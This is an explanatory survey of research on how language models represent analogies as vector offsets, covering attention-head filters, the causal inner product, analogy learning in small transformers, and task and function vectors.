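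Because L is linear, the expression equals L·(Athens − Greece + China). If the raw sum differs from Beijing by some vector e, the filtered sum differs from L·Beijing by L·e. The filter therefore helps when e lies mostly in directions that L shrinks, as with the alphabet coordinate in the small example. It can't help if the meanings themselves don't form a parallelogram.

On capitals, the meaning filter raised accuracy from 47% for raw hidden states to 80%, about as good as the model's own answers when given five worked examples in the prompt. Filtering for spelling worked better on relations such as code to coding, where accuracy rose from around 30% to around 80%. In the 14 categories of Mikolov's test, the meaning filter generally did better on relations of meaning and the spelling filter on changes of word form. Either filter worked for plural nouns, but only the spelling filter worked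 for plural verbs, as in search and searches, possibly because this ending has more to do with agreement than meaning. Some relations, including opposites and many-to-one relations, failed for reasons that no filter of this kind can fix.

Any sum of head matrices might have helped a little, so the team also tried the sum over all the heads in the model. This did worse than the better of the two filters in 11 of the 14 categories, all except adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. The choice of heads therefore matters for most relations.

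L keeps some of every direction in the hidden states, so it doesn't strictly project them onto a small "semantic subspace". One head's matrix has a rank of at most 128 in this model, but L is the sum of 80 of them, and together they fill all 4,096 dimensions. The team then kept only the r directions of L with the largest singular values and set the rest to zero. Accuracy stayed about the same down to r = 256, a sixteenth of the dimensions. Feucht points out that it also didn't improve, so the weaker directions seem to be unnecessary but harmless. The 256 directions are combinations of the model's coordinates picked out by L, so this result doesn't mean that the other 94% of a hidden state is free of meaning.

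The test is stricter than most earlier ones because the query words stayed among the candidates, and many of the errors were query words. Linzen had shown that excluding query words makes word vectors look much better than they are. But the candidates come only from the task's own list, which makes the test easier. The smaller currency task covers 30 countries, so each answer there competes with a few dozen words, whereas Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The headline figures also come from the best layer for each method. The team ran the arithmetic on only one model and did not add any of the filtered offsets back to see whether the output changed. They speculate that later feedforward layers do this kind of arithmetic on the vectors that the meaning-copying heads deliver.

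Another way of removing distractions has a similar effect. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied directions that sparse autoencoders had extracted from language models. They found much better parallelograms after removing directions that encode features such as word length, which they did with linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method for separating groups.

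### Whole sentences

Parallelograms also appear in models newer than Llama-2, at least for simple sentences. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef.", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They took the hidden state at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They suspected that this vector is roughly the sum of a constant and three other vectors, one each for "actor as subject", "see as verb" and "chef as object". If so, replacing "actor" with "linguist" changes only the subject vector, and the hidden state shifts by the same offset whatever the other words are.

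A fitted sum of this kind explained more than 60% of the variation in the hidden states of all three language models, and more than 90% in three models designed to produce sentence vectors. In one of these, ModernBERT, the offsets for the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. Offsets computed from the fitted sum completed analogies at least as accurately as offsets between real sentence vectors. Like Feucht and colleagues, Zhang and McCoy kept the query items among the candidate answers.

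However, this kind of analogy is easier than the one with Athens and Beijing. Both sentence pairs make the same word substitution, so the model only has to treat "actor" consistently. For capitals, the step from Greece to Athens must match the step from China to Beijing, which are entirely different words. The sentence pairs also all follow one template.

### Changing how angles are measured

Park and colleagues change the definition of a right angle instead of filtering the vectors. They do this for the last step of the model, where the final hidden state is multiplied by the unembedding vectors. They start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English to French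 and English to Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both changes at once.

A causal inner product is a way of computing dot products under which separable concepts are always at right angles. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the value of one separable concept says nothing about the value of the other. Learning that the word is French, for instance, shouldn't help anyone guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the options but still leaves one free number per dimension. With the simplest choice, the product of two offsets x and y is

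⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ C⁻¹ y

where C is the covariance matrix of all the unembedding vectors. In effect, this rescales the space until the cloud of words is equally wide in every direction, a step known as whitening.

For example, a vocabulary of four words could have king at (0, 0), queen at (1, 0), roi at (1, 1) and reine at (2, 1). The gender offset is then (1, 0) and the language offset is (1, 1), so the ordinary angle between them is 45 degrees. The inverse covariance matrix of these vectors, C⁻¹, has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8), so the causal product of the two offsets is 0, which makes them orthogonal under that product.

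The same matrix also converts an offset into a steering vector. Adding the gender offset (1, 0) to the final hidden state raises the score of "queen" by 1 relative to "king", but it also raises "roi" by 1. Multiplying the offset by C⁻¹ gives (4, −4), which raises "queen" by 4 relative to "king" when added and leaves "roi" unchanged. Park and colleagues prove that if a causal inner product exists and there are enough separable concepts, the offset between words is the direction to read from, and C⁻¹ times the offset is the direction to add. Their proof therefore connects the offset, readout and intervention claims.

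"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests 27 concepts in Llama-2-7b, most of them from the BATS analogy set, with between 4 and 63 word pairs each. For nearly all of them, the offsets between paired words aligned with the concept's average direction much better than the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs did. The clear exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as bus and seats. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated the hidden states of French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. Adding the gender vector after "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen" without changing the relative probability of "King" and "king". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", however, it made "woman" the most likely next word, not "queen".

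The causal inner product matters more for Gemma-2B than for Llama-2. In Llama-2, most separable concepts were already nearly at right angles under the ordinary dot product, and the causal inner product mainly corrected a few exceptions, such as the step from common to uncommon words. In Gemma-2B, the angles showed a sensible pattern only under the causal inner product.

The method needs pairs of single-token words that differ in only one respect, which rules out concepts like truthfulness. Even the standard example is ambiguous, because the step from king to queen could also represent a change from k to q or a move between neighbouring playing cards.

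### Right angles are common in high dimensions

Right angles are weak evidence in a space with thousands of dimensions, because random directions there are usually nearly perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. This standard deviation is about 0.016 for Llama-2 and 0.022 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that high dimensionality and the whitening step together explain the right angles that Park and colleagues found, including those in their later study of hierarchies such as animal and bird.

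Golechha and colleagues reran the code of that later study with other inputs. The directions for joy and sadness came out nearly at right angles, though one might expect them to be opposite. They also made up five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same geometry. It appeared for real animal categories even when they replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

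We can see why with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. Suppose a, b and c form a category whose vector p is their average. The step from the category to its member a is a − p, and (a − p) · p = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The step is exactly at right angles to p even though the category is meaningless.

But this objection concerns right angles, and a parallelogram requires parallel offsets. In 4,096 dimensions, unrelated offsets almost never point the same way by chance, so the comparison with 100,000 random word pairs is a suitable control for the claim that the offsets are parallel.

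Some of the remaining pattern in their results is harder to interpret. The English-to-French offset is far from orthogonal to the French-to-German offset but nearly orthogonal to the German-to-Spanish offset. The shared French words could produce this difference on their own, so it may not reflect meaningful structure. If a, b and c are random vectors of equal length in a high-dimensional space, the offsets b − a and c − b have a cosine similarity of about −0.5 because both contain b.

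As a control for hierarchies, Nava and Wyart shuffled the parents, so that "bird" might be paired with "plant" instead of "animal". This largely removed the near-right angles in Gemma-2B, with similar results with and without whitening. This shows that not every pair of concept vectors gives a right angle. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because nonsense categories would pass the test too. In the six-token example, let q be the average of d, e and f. The step from this wrong parent to a has a cosine similarity of −0.5 with q, compared with 0 for the right parent. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about comparisons with random vectors. A more convincing control would compare real categories with made-up ones of the same size.

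*Concepts Whisper* (2026) also used a strict control to test whether the causal inner product helps align the representations of different languages. The paper compared the causal directions with random directions that had the same set of scaling factors, so any advantage had to come from the directions themselves. Across 17 models and 4 language pairs, the causal directions brought no measurable improvement.

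### Why training could make offsets parallel

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives parallel offsets in language models from the task of predicting the next word. Its model, like that of Korchinski and colleagues, represents a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, which it calls concepts. A prompt determines some of these concepts for the next word. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open.

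One part of their argument closely follows the explanation for word2vec. For a final hidden state h, the unembedding step gives

(queen − king) · h = log [ p(queen | h) / p(king | h) ]

If this ratio is the same for queen and king as for woman and man in every prompt that leaves gender open, the two offsets must agree in every direction that the hidden states of those prompts cover, though they may differ elsewhere. The ratios are equal if the concepts are independent, but real concepts often aren't.

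The other part concerns prompts that do settle gender, after which the probability of the wrong word should be almost zero. With this output formula, it reaches zero only if the gap between the two scores grows forever, so training keeps pushing the offset further in whatever direction best separates male prompts from female ones. That direction depends on the prompts and not on the word pair, so the offsets of all pairs gradually turn towards it. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified problem with one prompt for each value of the concept and fixed hidden states. In a further theorem, training also changes the hidden states. If all the vectors start at right angles to each other with equal lengths, the offsets between hidden states line up with the offsets between unembedding vectors. This could explain why ordinary angles work fairly well in Llama-2.

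In simulations with three to seven concepts, randomly chosen probabilities and as many dimensions as concepts, the offsets for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more. Jiang and colleagues then compared the offsets between translated sentences with those between translated words in Llama-2-7b. The average offset between the hidden states of French and Spanish sentences was more similar to matching word offsets than to unrelated ones. The similarities were lower than in the simulations, which they attribute partly to the complexity of real language and partly to concepts that may need more than one dimension.

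Like Park's proof, Jiang's theorems cover only the final hidden state. The meaning-copying heads of Feucht and colleagues are concentrated in the early and middle layers, so neither result explains why filtering with those heads produces parallelograms. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) develops the theory of the output step further but leaves extending the geometry to intermediate layers for future research.

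## How does a transformer learn to solve an analogy by adding a vector?

It is hard to tell which analogies a pretrained language model works out and which it has memorised, because it has been trained on so much text. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts so that they could watch analogical reasoning develop. The models learned to complete analogies that were not in their training data, apparently by adding the same vector to every input.

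### Two families with the same relations

Suppose Ann is Bob's mother and Carl's aunt, and in another family Dora is Ed's mother and Fred's aunt. The families have the same structure, so Ann corresponds to Dora, Bob to Ed and Carl to Fred. Anyone who knows the relations and the first two correspondences can work out the third.

Minegishi and colleagues set their models the same kind of problem, with meaningless tokens instead of names. They split these tokens, the entities, into two sets of equal size. In the first set they gave every ordered pair of entities a random relation label, but never let one entity have the same relation to two others. They then copied the labels to the corresponding pairs in the second set. The training data contain three types of fact, and the model always has to predict the last token:

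| Type of fact | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One relation | Ann, mother of | Bob |
| Two relations | Ann, mother of, cousin of | Carl |
| Correspondence | Ann, f | Dora |

Every correspondence uses the same token, f. Minegishi's team calls it a functor, a term from category theory for a mapping between two systems that preserves the relations inside them. For example, if Ann is Bob's mother, Ann's counterpart must be the mother of Bob's counterpart.

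The team left some correspondences out of the training data and tested the model on those. By default, there were 20 entities and 10,000 relation labels, and the test set contained 10% of the correspondences. Since 20 entities form only 10 correspondences, each default run tested just one. The reported results are averages over three runs, so the default accuracy is based on about three questions.

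A lucky guess is less likely than this suggests, because the missing answer never follows f in training. A model that had only learned which tokens tend to follow f would rank it low. The team also ran larger versions with 100 entities, divided into two, four or five sets. For each set after the first, a separate version of f mapped the first set to it. Holding out 10% left five to eight test questions per run. The models learned the analogies in all three versions, and fastest with five sets, perhaps because each set was smaller.

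### Facts first, analogies last

The default model has one layer, one attention head and vectors of 128 numbers. It first learned the facts it was trained on, then answered two-relation questions it had not seen, and only later completed new correspondences.

The second stage may be less impressive than it looks, because a model can answer its questions without ever identifying Bob as the middle step. Each set of 10 entities has 90 ordered pairs. With 10,000 labels to choose from, a pair has less than a 1% chance of sharing its label with another pair in its set. The last label therefore almost always narrows the answer down to two entities, one in each set. For example, "cousin of" would leave only Carl and Fred, and the first name in the question shows which family is meant. This shortcut could explain why accuracy on these questions closely followed accuracy on the training data. It doesn't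 work for the correspondences, because f is the same for all of them.

### What makes the analogies appear or fail

The model never learned the analogies with 100 relation labels, learned them but later lost the ability with 1,000, and succeeded with the default of 10,000. Having few labels likely hurts because labels repeat more often, which makes it harder to tell entities apart by their relations. With 100 labels, a pair shares its label with at least one other pair in its set about 57% of the time, compared with about 8% for 1,000 labels.

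In the run with 1,000 labels, corresponding entities first moved closer together in the embedding space, then moved apart as accuracy fell. Minegishi and colleagues suspect that the model began to fit its training facts too closely and destroyed the structure the analogies depended on.

Adding entities delayed learning on the analogies much more than on the two-relation questions. The model failed completely when the team held out 90% of the correspondences. With 20 entities, that leaves only one example showing what f does.

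Two further experiments changed the relations. In one, the team removed some of the one-relation facts from training. After large cuts, the model could still answer two-relation questions but no longer learned the analogies. In the other, the team replaced some of the labels copied to the second set with random ones, so the two sets no longer matched exactly. Accuracy on the analogies fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the relations to find an entity's counterpart.

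Training settings and model size also affect whether a model learns the analogies. Weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, made the analogies appear earlier at strengths of 0.01 and 0.1 but prevented them at a strength of 1. Models with a width of 64, meaning that their vectors had 64 numbers, almost never learned them. Widths of 128 and 256 worked better, but results got worse again at 512. Deeper models did badly until the team tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. The width experiments used the same learning rate for every model, so the poor result at 512 may also be due to the learning rate rather than the model's size.

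Real analogies rarely come with a special token that marks them, so the team also tested a version without f. The input lists three entities from the first set and the counterparts of the first two, and the model has to supply the third counterpart. Models could learn this too, but accuracy levelled off at a lower value.

### Why one vector could be enough

In this task an entity has just two attributes: its role in the web of relations and the set it belongs to. This resembles Korchinski's account of word vectors, in which a word is a list of independent attributes. If each entity's vector is the sum of a role vector and a set vector, the role cancels when we subtract an entity from its counterpart:

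Dora − Ann = (mother's role + second family) − (mother's role + first family) = second family − first family

The offset from Bob to Ed is the same as the offset from Carl to Fred. If the embedding of f equals this offset, adding it to the embedding of any member of the first family gives the embedding of the corresponding member of the second, even if the training data did not include that correspondence.

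Training on the facts about relations favours representing roles in this way. Every relation that leads to Bob in one family, such as "mother of", leads to Ed in the other. Bob and Ed therefore need to score highly after the same labels, which is easier if their unembedding vectors have a large part in common.

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) proves that training can align vectors in this way, for a simplified transformer block and a different kind of analogy. Suppose the training facts are that finches have feathers, wrens have feathers and finches lay eggs. The test is whether the model concludes that wrens lay eggs. All entities start with embeddings at right angles to each other. When the model trains on all three types of fact together, with enough weight on the shared property, its attention layer learns to map finch and wren to almost the same direction, so whatever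 the next layer learns about finches also applies to wrens.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the order of training matters. If the model first learns that finches and wrens both have feathers, and then that finches lay eggs, it correctly infers that wrens lay eggs. If it first learns that wrens have feathers and finches lay eggs, and only then that finches have feathers, it can fit all three facts and still fail to make that inference. This result depends partly on the training procedure in the proof, which freezes the attention layer before the second phase, so the model can no longer give the two birds similar vectors in that layer. But the researchers report that experiments with ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters broadly agree with the theory.

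The theorem explains how entities with shared properties come to have similar vectors, but not how pairs of entities come to differ by a common offset. The conclusion about eggs would still follow if finch and wren had identical vectors, but Ann and Dora must have different vectors because the model has to answer "Dora" when it gets "Ann, f".

### How the model applies the vector

The model predicts the answer from its hidden state at the position of f, which is the sum of the embedding of f and the outputs of the attention head and the feedforward part. If the head passes on the source embedding almost unchanged and the feedforward part changes little, the hidden state is roughly the source plus f:

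target ≈ source + f

However, the head's matrix could rotate or stretch the source embedding. The model would then be applying an affine map, and f would supply only the vector that the map adds. Minegishi and colleagues therefore tracked three quantities during training to test whether the model performs a translation.

The first was the attention weight from f to the source entity, which shows how much the head uses the source. This weight tended to rise before the model could complete the analogies.

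The second, called Dirichlet energy, is the sum of the squared distances between corresponding entities:

E = Σ A(i, j) ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

Here h(i) is the embedding of entity i, and A(i, j) is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy fell sharply before accuracy rose. In plots of the embeddings, the two sets had no common arrangement before training, but after about 1,000 steps they had lined up.

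Low energy means that counterparts lie close together, but their offsets need not be parallel. Suppose Ann is at (0, 0), Bob at (4, 0) and Carl at (0, 4). The table gives two possible arrangements of the other family.

| | Dora | Ed | Fred | Offsets | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close together | (0.1, 0) | (3.9, 0) | (0, 4.1) | (0.1, 0), (−0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) | 0.03 |
| Parallel | (3, 0) | (7, 0) | (3, 4) | (3, 0), (3, 0), (3, 0) | 27 |

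The energies count each pair once. In the first arrangement, the energy is tiny, but the offsets have no common direction. In the second, one vector works exactly for all three pairs, although the energy is 900 times higher. Energy also depends on scale, since shrinking every vector tenfold divides it by 100 without changing any angle. The team notes that the energy can rise slightly late in training because the embeddings grow longer.

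The third measure, parallelism, tests the translation more directly. It is the cosine similarity between f and the step from source to target:

parallelism = cos(h′(target) − h(source), h(f))

Here h(source) and h(f) are embeddings, while h′(target) is the target's unembedding vector, because the model uses that vector to score the target as an answer. With the positions in the table and f set to (1, 0), the parallel arrangement scores 1 for every pair, while the other arrangement scores 1, −1 and 0. In the trained models, parallelism and accuracy rose together, both for correspondences in the training data and for new ones. But cosine similarity ignores length, so a score of 1 does not guarantee that h(source) + h(f) equals h′(target). For example, with f at (1, 0), Ann + f is at (1, 0), two units from Dora at (3, 0).

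The team also tested whether adding f preserves an entity's role. They trained a probe that multiplies the embeddings of two entities by a matrix to predict whether a given relation holds between them, and it reached 81.1% accuracy. A measure of how strongly this matrix interacts with f fell from 0.624 to 0.108 during training, so adding f to an entity's embedding came to have little effect on the relations the probe detected.

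These results fit the idea that the model adds a vector, but Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational. They did not, for example, replace the embedding of f with the average offset between counterparts to see whether the model still gave the right answers. They suggest trying activation patching and direct edits to the geometry next. A translation can be enough for tasks of this kind. In *On the Geometry of Analogical Reasoning in Latent Space*, Dats (2026) built a model around a shared displacement between example pairs, but the translation was part of that model's design, whereas Minegishi's transformers had to learn it.

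### The same puzzle in Gemma and Llama

To look for a similar mechanism in pretrained models, Minegishi and colleagues put a small version of the task into a prompt. In the prompt, entity 1 has relation a to entity 2 and relation b to entity 3. Entity 6 has relation a to entity 4 and relation b to entity 7. Entity 1 corresponds to entity 6, and the task is to find which entity corresponds to entity 3. Google's Gemma-2-2B gave the correct answer, entity 7, a probability of 74%.

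Success depended heavily on the prompt's format, which marked each entity with the letter e and angle brackets. Without these marks, the probability of the right answer fell to 9%, below that of 6. The model also gave 6 a higher probability than the right answer when the prompt used the notation from the small models' training data.

The team then measured the Dirichlet energy in each layer and used the logit lens to track the probability of the right answer. In both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the energy fell in the later layers while the probability rose. Counterparts moved closer together from layer to layer within a single forward pass, as they had during training in the small transformer. Llama models showed a similar pattern. With more entities, the probability peaked in later layers.

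A linear probe trained on the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B typically decoded the answer from earlier layers than the lens did, and its accuracy also improved as the energy fell.

These results are weaker evidence for vector addition than those from the small models, because they rely on energy and plots of the hidden states instead of parallelism. As in the example with the two families, corresponding entities can move together without acquiring a common offset. Energy would also fall if all the entities moved closer together. Comparing corresponding entities with unrelated ones would rule this out.

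The prompts also allow simpler solutions. Entities 3 and 7 both come last in their lists, so a model could match them by position. The team avoided a prompt in which adding 3 to an entity's number would always give its counterpart, but some of the longer prompts allow this kind of arithmetic. In the version with five entities per set, the prompt pairs 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, and the model has to find the counterpart of 5. It could get the answer, 10, by adding 5.

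A transformer could also solve the original prompt by looking up entity 7, without adding a constant vector to entity 3. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, 2025) describes attention heads that work with abstract variables, which stand for whatever tokens fill a given place in a pattern. Heads in intermediate layers predict which variable comes next, and heads in later layers look up the token it stands for.

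Minegishi and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-9B on E-KAR, using 868 multiple-choice analogy questions in natural language. For each question, the model had to choose which of several word pairs had the same relation as a given pair. The energy between the given pair and the correct option fell from layer to layer, and the probability of the correct option rose afterwards. This extends the pattern to real words. However, they measured the energy only for the correct option, so it is unclear whether the given pair also moved closer to the wrong ones.

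### *Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to whom?

In Minegishi's main task, the token f specifies which transformation to apply. In an ordinary analogy, the model has to infer the relation from the first pair and then apply it to a new item. In *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025), Lee, Song and colleagues studied where this process fails in pretrained models, using prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", for which the answer is George Orwell. They edited hidden states and measured the effect on the answer, so they could test causes that Minegishi's team could only infer from correlations. But they did not test whether the models apply the relation by adding a constant vector.

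A model can fail such a question because it doesn't know who wrote *1984*, or answer it correctly without using the first pair. Lee and colleagues filtered out both cases. They collected about 50,000 analogies from a database of related pairs, leaving out relations that can have several answers or change over time. For each model, they kept only the analogies for which it could complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is". They then removed those that the model could still solve without "Jane Austen" or without the whole first pair.

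For each of three models, between 1,733 and 2,600 analogies passed the knowledge filter. The models completed only 43% to 57% of these correctly, although they had encoded the facts involved. The experiments used 500 correct and 500 incorrect cases for each model.

The first experiment blocked the last token from attending to one earlier part of the prompt at a time, over a window of a fifth of the layers. Blocking *Persuasion* made little difference. Blocking Jane Austen, the second item of the first pair, or *1984*, the new item, in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer, with the effect for Jane Austen appearing in slightly earlier layers. By the time the model answers, it seems to draw mainly on these two items. When the model answered incorrectly, blocking the word "as" in the early and middle layers also had a strong effect, which suggested that something may go wrong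 at that word.

Lee and colleagues then tried to read the contents of the hidden states. They copied the hidden state of "Jane Austen" into another prompt. This prompt gave several pairs with their relations and ended with "Persuasion is to" and the copied vector. If the model continued with "author of", they concluded that the vector contained the relation. They used a similar method to check whether the vector contained facts about the entity itself.

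Facts about the entities were equally easy to recover whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but the relation was much harder to recover when the model failed. This difference is informative, but the readout prompts make the relation much easier to infer. The prompt for Jane Austen contains *Persuasion*, and the one for *1984* contains George Orwell. A model that recognises both names can work out "author of" while reading the prompt, even if the copied vector never contained it.

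### Two places to fail

If a model fails only because it has not identified the relation, a better first pair should help. Lee and colleagues tested this on three relations: author, composer and official language. They replaced the first pair in each failed analogy with one from an analogy that the model had solved, keeping the relation the same. For the cases that still failed, they copied the hidden state of the second item, such as Jane Austen, to the position of "as". Both changes repaired a substantial share of the errors:

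| Model | Fixed by a new first pair | Fixed by copying, among the remaining errors | Fixed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models have trouble both identifying the relation and applying it. People mostly struggle to identify the relation, but have little difficulty applying it once they do. Copying worked best when the vector came from the early or middle layers of the second item and went into an early layer at "as". The later layers could then process it further.

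Both repair rates may somewhat overstate how many errors these causes explain. Replacing the first pair also changes the prompt, which might change some answers for unrelated reasons. A comparison with first pairs from other failed analogies would show how many. In the copying experiment, the team tried every combination of source and destination layer and reported the best, which favours combinations that did well by chance. Even so, between 38% and 50% of the errors remained after both repairs.

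The copying experiment also doesn't show how the model represents the relation, because it copied the whole hidden state. That state contains information about Jane Austen as well as about authorship, and any of this information might have contributed to the result.

### Matching stories

Some analogies involve whole situations. Something good follows a misfortune both when someone misses a train and then meets a dear friend, and when someone gets injured and comes back stronger, though the two stories have little in common on the surface. Lee and colleagues tested three chat models on 360 questions about such stories. Each question offered one story with the same structure as the original and one that shared many of its nouns. A model succeeded only if it chose the story with the same structure in both orders of the options, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Llama-2-13b-chat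 succeeded on 42% of the questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 55% and Gemma-2-9B-it on 61%.

Linear probes could use the outputs of the attention heads to distinguish the two kinds of story. In layers 20 to 30 of the Qwen model, their average accuracy was 82.9%, far higher than the model's score on the questions. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the probes were trained for the task and did not have to be right in both orders. Still, the gap suggests that the model may hold information about the analogy that it does not use in its answer.

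The team also counted how many tokens in two stories were each other's closest match by cosine similarity, and divided the count by the length of the shorter story. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model chose correctly, the original story had more such matches with the analogous story than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the distractor had more matches in most layers. Like Dirichlet energy, this score measures how close corresponding items are, not whether the steps from "water" to "air" and from "house" to "lungs" are parallel.

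## Can a task shown by examples be captured in one vector?

Lee and colleagues repaired some failed analogies by copying the whole hidden state of "Jane Austen" to another word. Three papers from 2023 showed that a transferred vector can also make a model perform a task that its prompt never mentions. All three studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For instance, a model given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" may answer "Yellow".

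### From Poland to Warsaw

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium one worked example about Somalia, then asked it for the capital of Poland. They applied the logit lens to the last token after each layer. The top-ranked token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The feedforward part of layer 19 caused the switch by adding a vector to the residual stream.

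To test whether this vector means "get the capital" in general, they wrote prompts such as "table mug free China", repeated several times. The repetition leads the model to predict "China" next, but the prompt doesn't mention capitals. When they replaced the outputs of the last six feedforward layers with the vector from the Polish prompt, "Beijing" became the model's top prediction.

Over all countries, the correct capital came first only 21.3% of the time, although its typical rank improved from about 10th to about 3rd. For about 37% of the countries, the capital vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had never learned a strong link between these countries and their capitals. A vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5% of cases and one for the past tense in 7.8%. In GPT-J, a larger model, the capitalising vector worked well, but the other two had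 weaker effects. These success rates are modest, but each vector came from a single prompt and moved many unrelated words towards the right answer.

The model seems to use the update when it recalls something from training, not when it copies from the prompt. When the prompt already stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, the logit lens showed "Warsaw" from layer 16 without first showing "Poland". Merullo and colleagues also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on two versions of a question about the colour of an object. The model had to turn "brown" into "Brown" if the answer in the worked example was "Silver", but could copy "brown" from the prompt if it was "silver". Removing 24 of BLOOM's feedforward parts lowered accuracy by 73 percentage points, to 1%, when the model had to change the word, but by only 17 points when it could copy it. This shows that recall needs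 the feedforward parts, but not that they always work by adding a constant vector.

### Replacing the examples with a vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) asked in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* whether a model condenses its examples into a single vector before it applies them. They ended a prompt like the one about fruit with a different item, such as "Plum", so that the last arrow's hidden state could not already contain the answer for corn. They took this hidden state from a middle layer and called it a task vector. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's hidden state with the task vector.

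The experiments covered 18 tasks, including translation, plurals and capitals, on seven models. With the task vector, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal in-context accuracy. Without the vector or any examples, they reached only 10–20%. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When those examples paired present and past tenses but the vector came from a task with "-ing" forms, LLaMA 7B produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

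This differs from adding an offset to a word, because the task vector replaces the arrow's hidden state instead of being added to it. The later layers must get "Corn" from its own position and combine it with the task. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that such a vector has formed when the model does nearly as well with it as with the examples, and better than without either.

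### How to extract a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built their vector from a few attention heads instead of a whole hidden state. For the task of naming capitals in GPT-J, which has 28 layers of 16 heads each, the procedure is as follows.

1. Write 100 prompts that each list ten countries with their capitals and end with another country. Keep to prompts that the model answers correctly. Record what each of the 448 heads adds to the last token's hidden state, and average this over the prompts.
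2. Write 25 prompts in which the capitals are in the wrong order, so that Greece might stand next to Tokyo. These prompts still contain countries and capitals but no longer show how they belong together.
3. Run one of the shuffled prompts, ending with Peru, and note the probability of "Lima". Run it again with one head's output replaced by that head's average from the correct prompts. If the probability rises from 10% to 14%, the head has an effect of 0.04 on this prompt.
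4. Repeat this for every head, prompt and task, and average each head's effects. Todd and colleagues used 18 tasks for GPT-J and kept the ten heads with the largest averages. The same ten heads serve every task.
5. Add up these ten heads' average outputs on the correct capital prompts. The sum is the function vector for capitals.
6. Give the model a country with no examples and add the vector to the last token's hidden state after layer 9, about a third of the way through.

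In symbols, the last two steps are

v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀ and h → h + v

where ā₁ to ā₁₀ are the average outputs of the ten heads and h is the hidden state of the last token.

With this vector, GPT-J named the right capital for 83.2% of countries without seeing any examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the vector it continued "you think of Amsterdam".

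Todd and colleagues report averages over six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures count only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The choice of heads matters. Adding the average of the whole hidden state to GPT-J instead raised accuracy without examples to only 9.5%. Results also vary widely between tasks, and the vector for past tenses reached only 19.7% in GPT-J.

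*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects the heads that make up a function vector without patching. It ranks heads by how far their output on task prompts differs from what it would be on average text. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some of these heads push towards the correct answer while others push against it. The sum of their outputs can still induce the task, so a function vector's success does not show that every head in it helps.

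### Why a function vector is more than an offset

If the relation between countries and capitals were a plain offset, adding it to the vector for Greece would give the vector for Athens, and the residual stream would carry the offset to the output from any layer. Todd and colleagues add a function vector to GPT-J at layer 9, and the 19 layers after it can process the sum in non-linear ways. The same vector had almost no effect when they added it in the late layers, which suggests that it works by triggering later computation. Merullo's updates behave more like offsets, since they work best late in the network.

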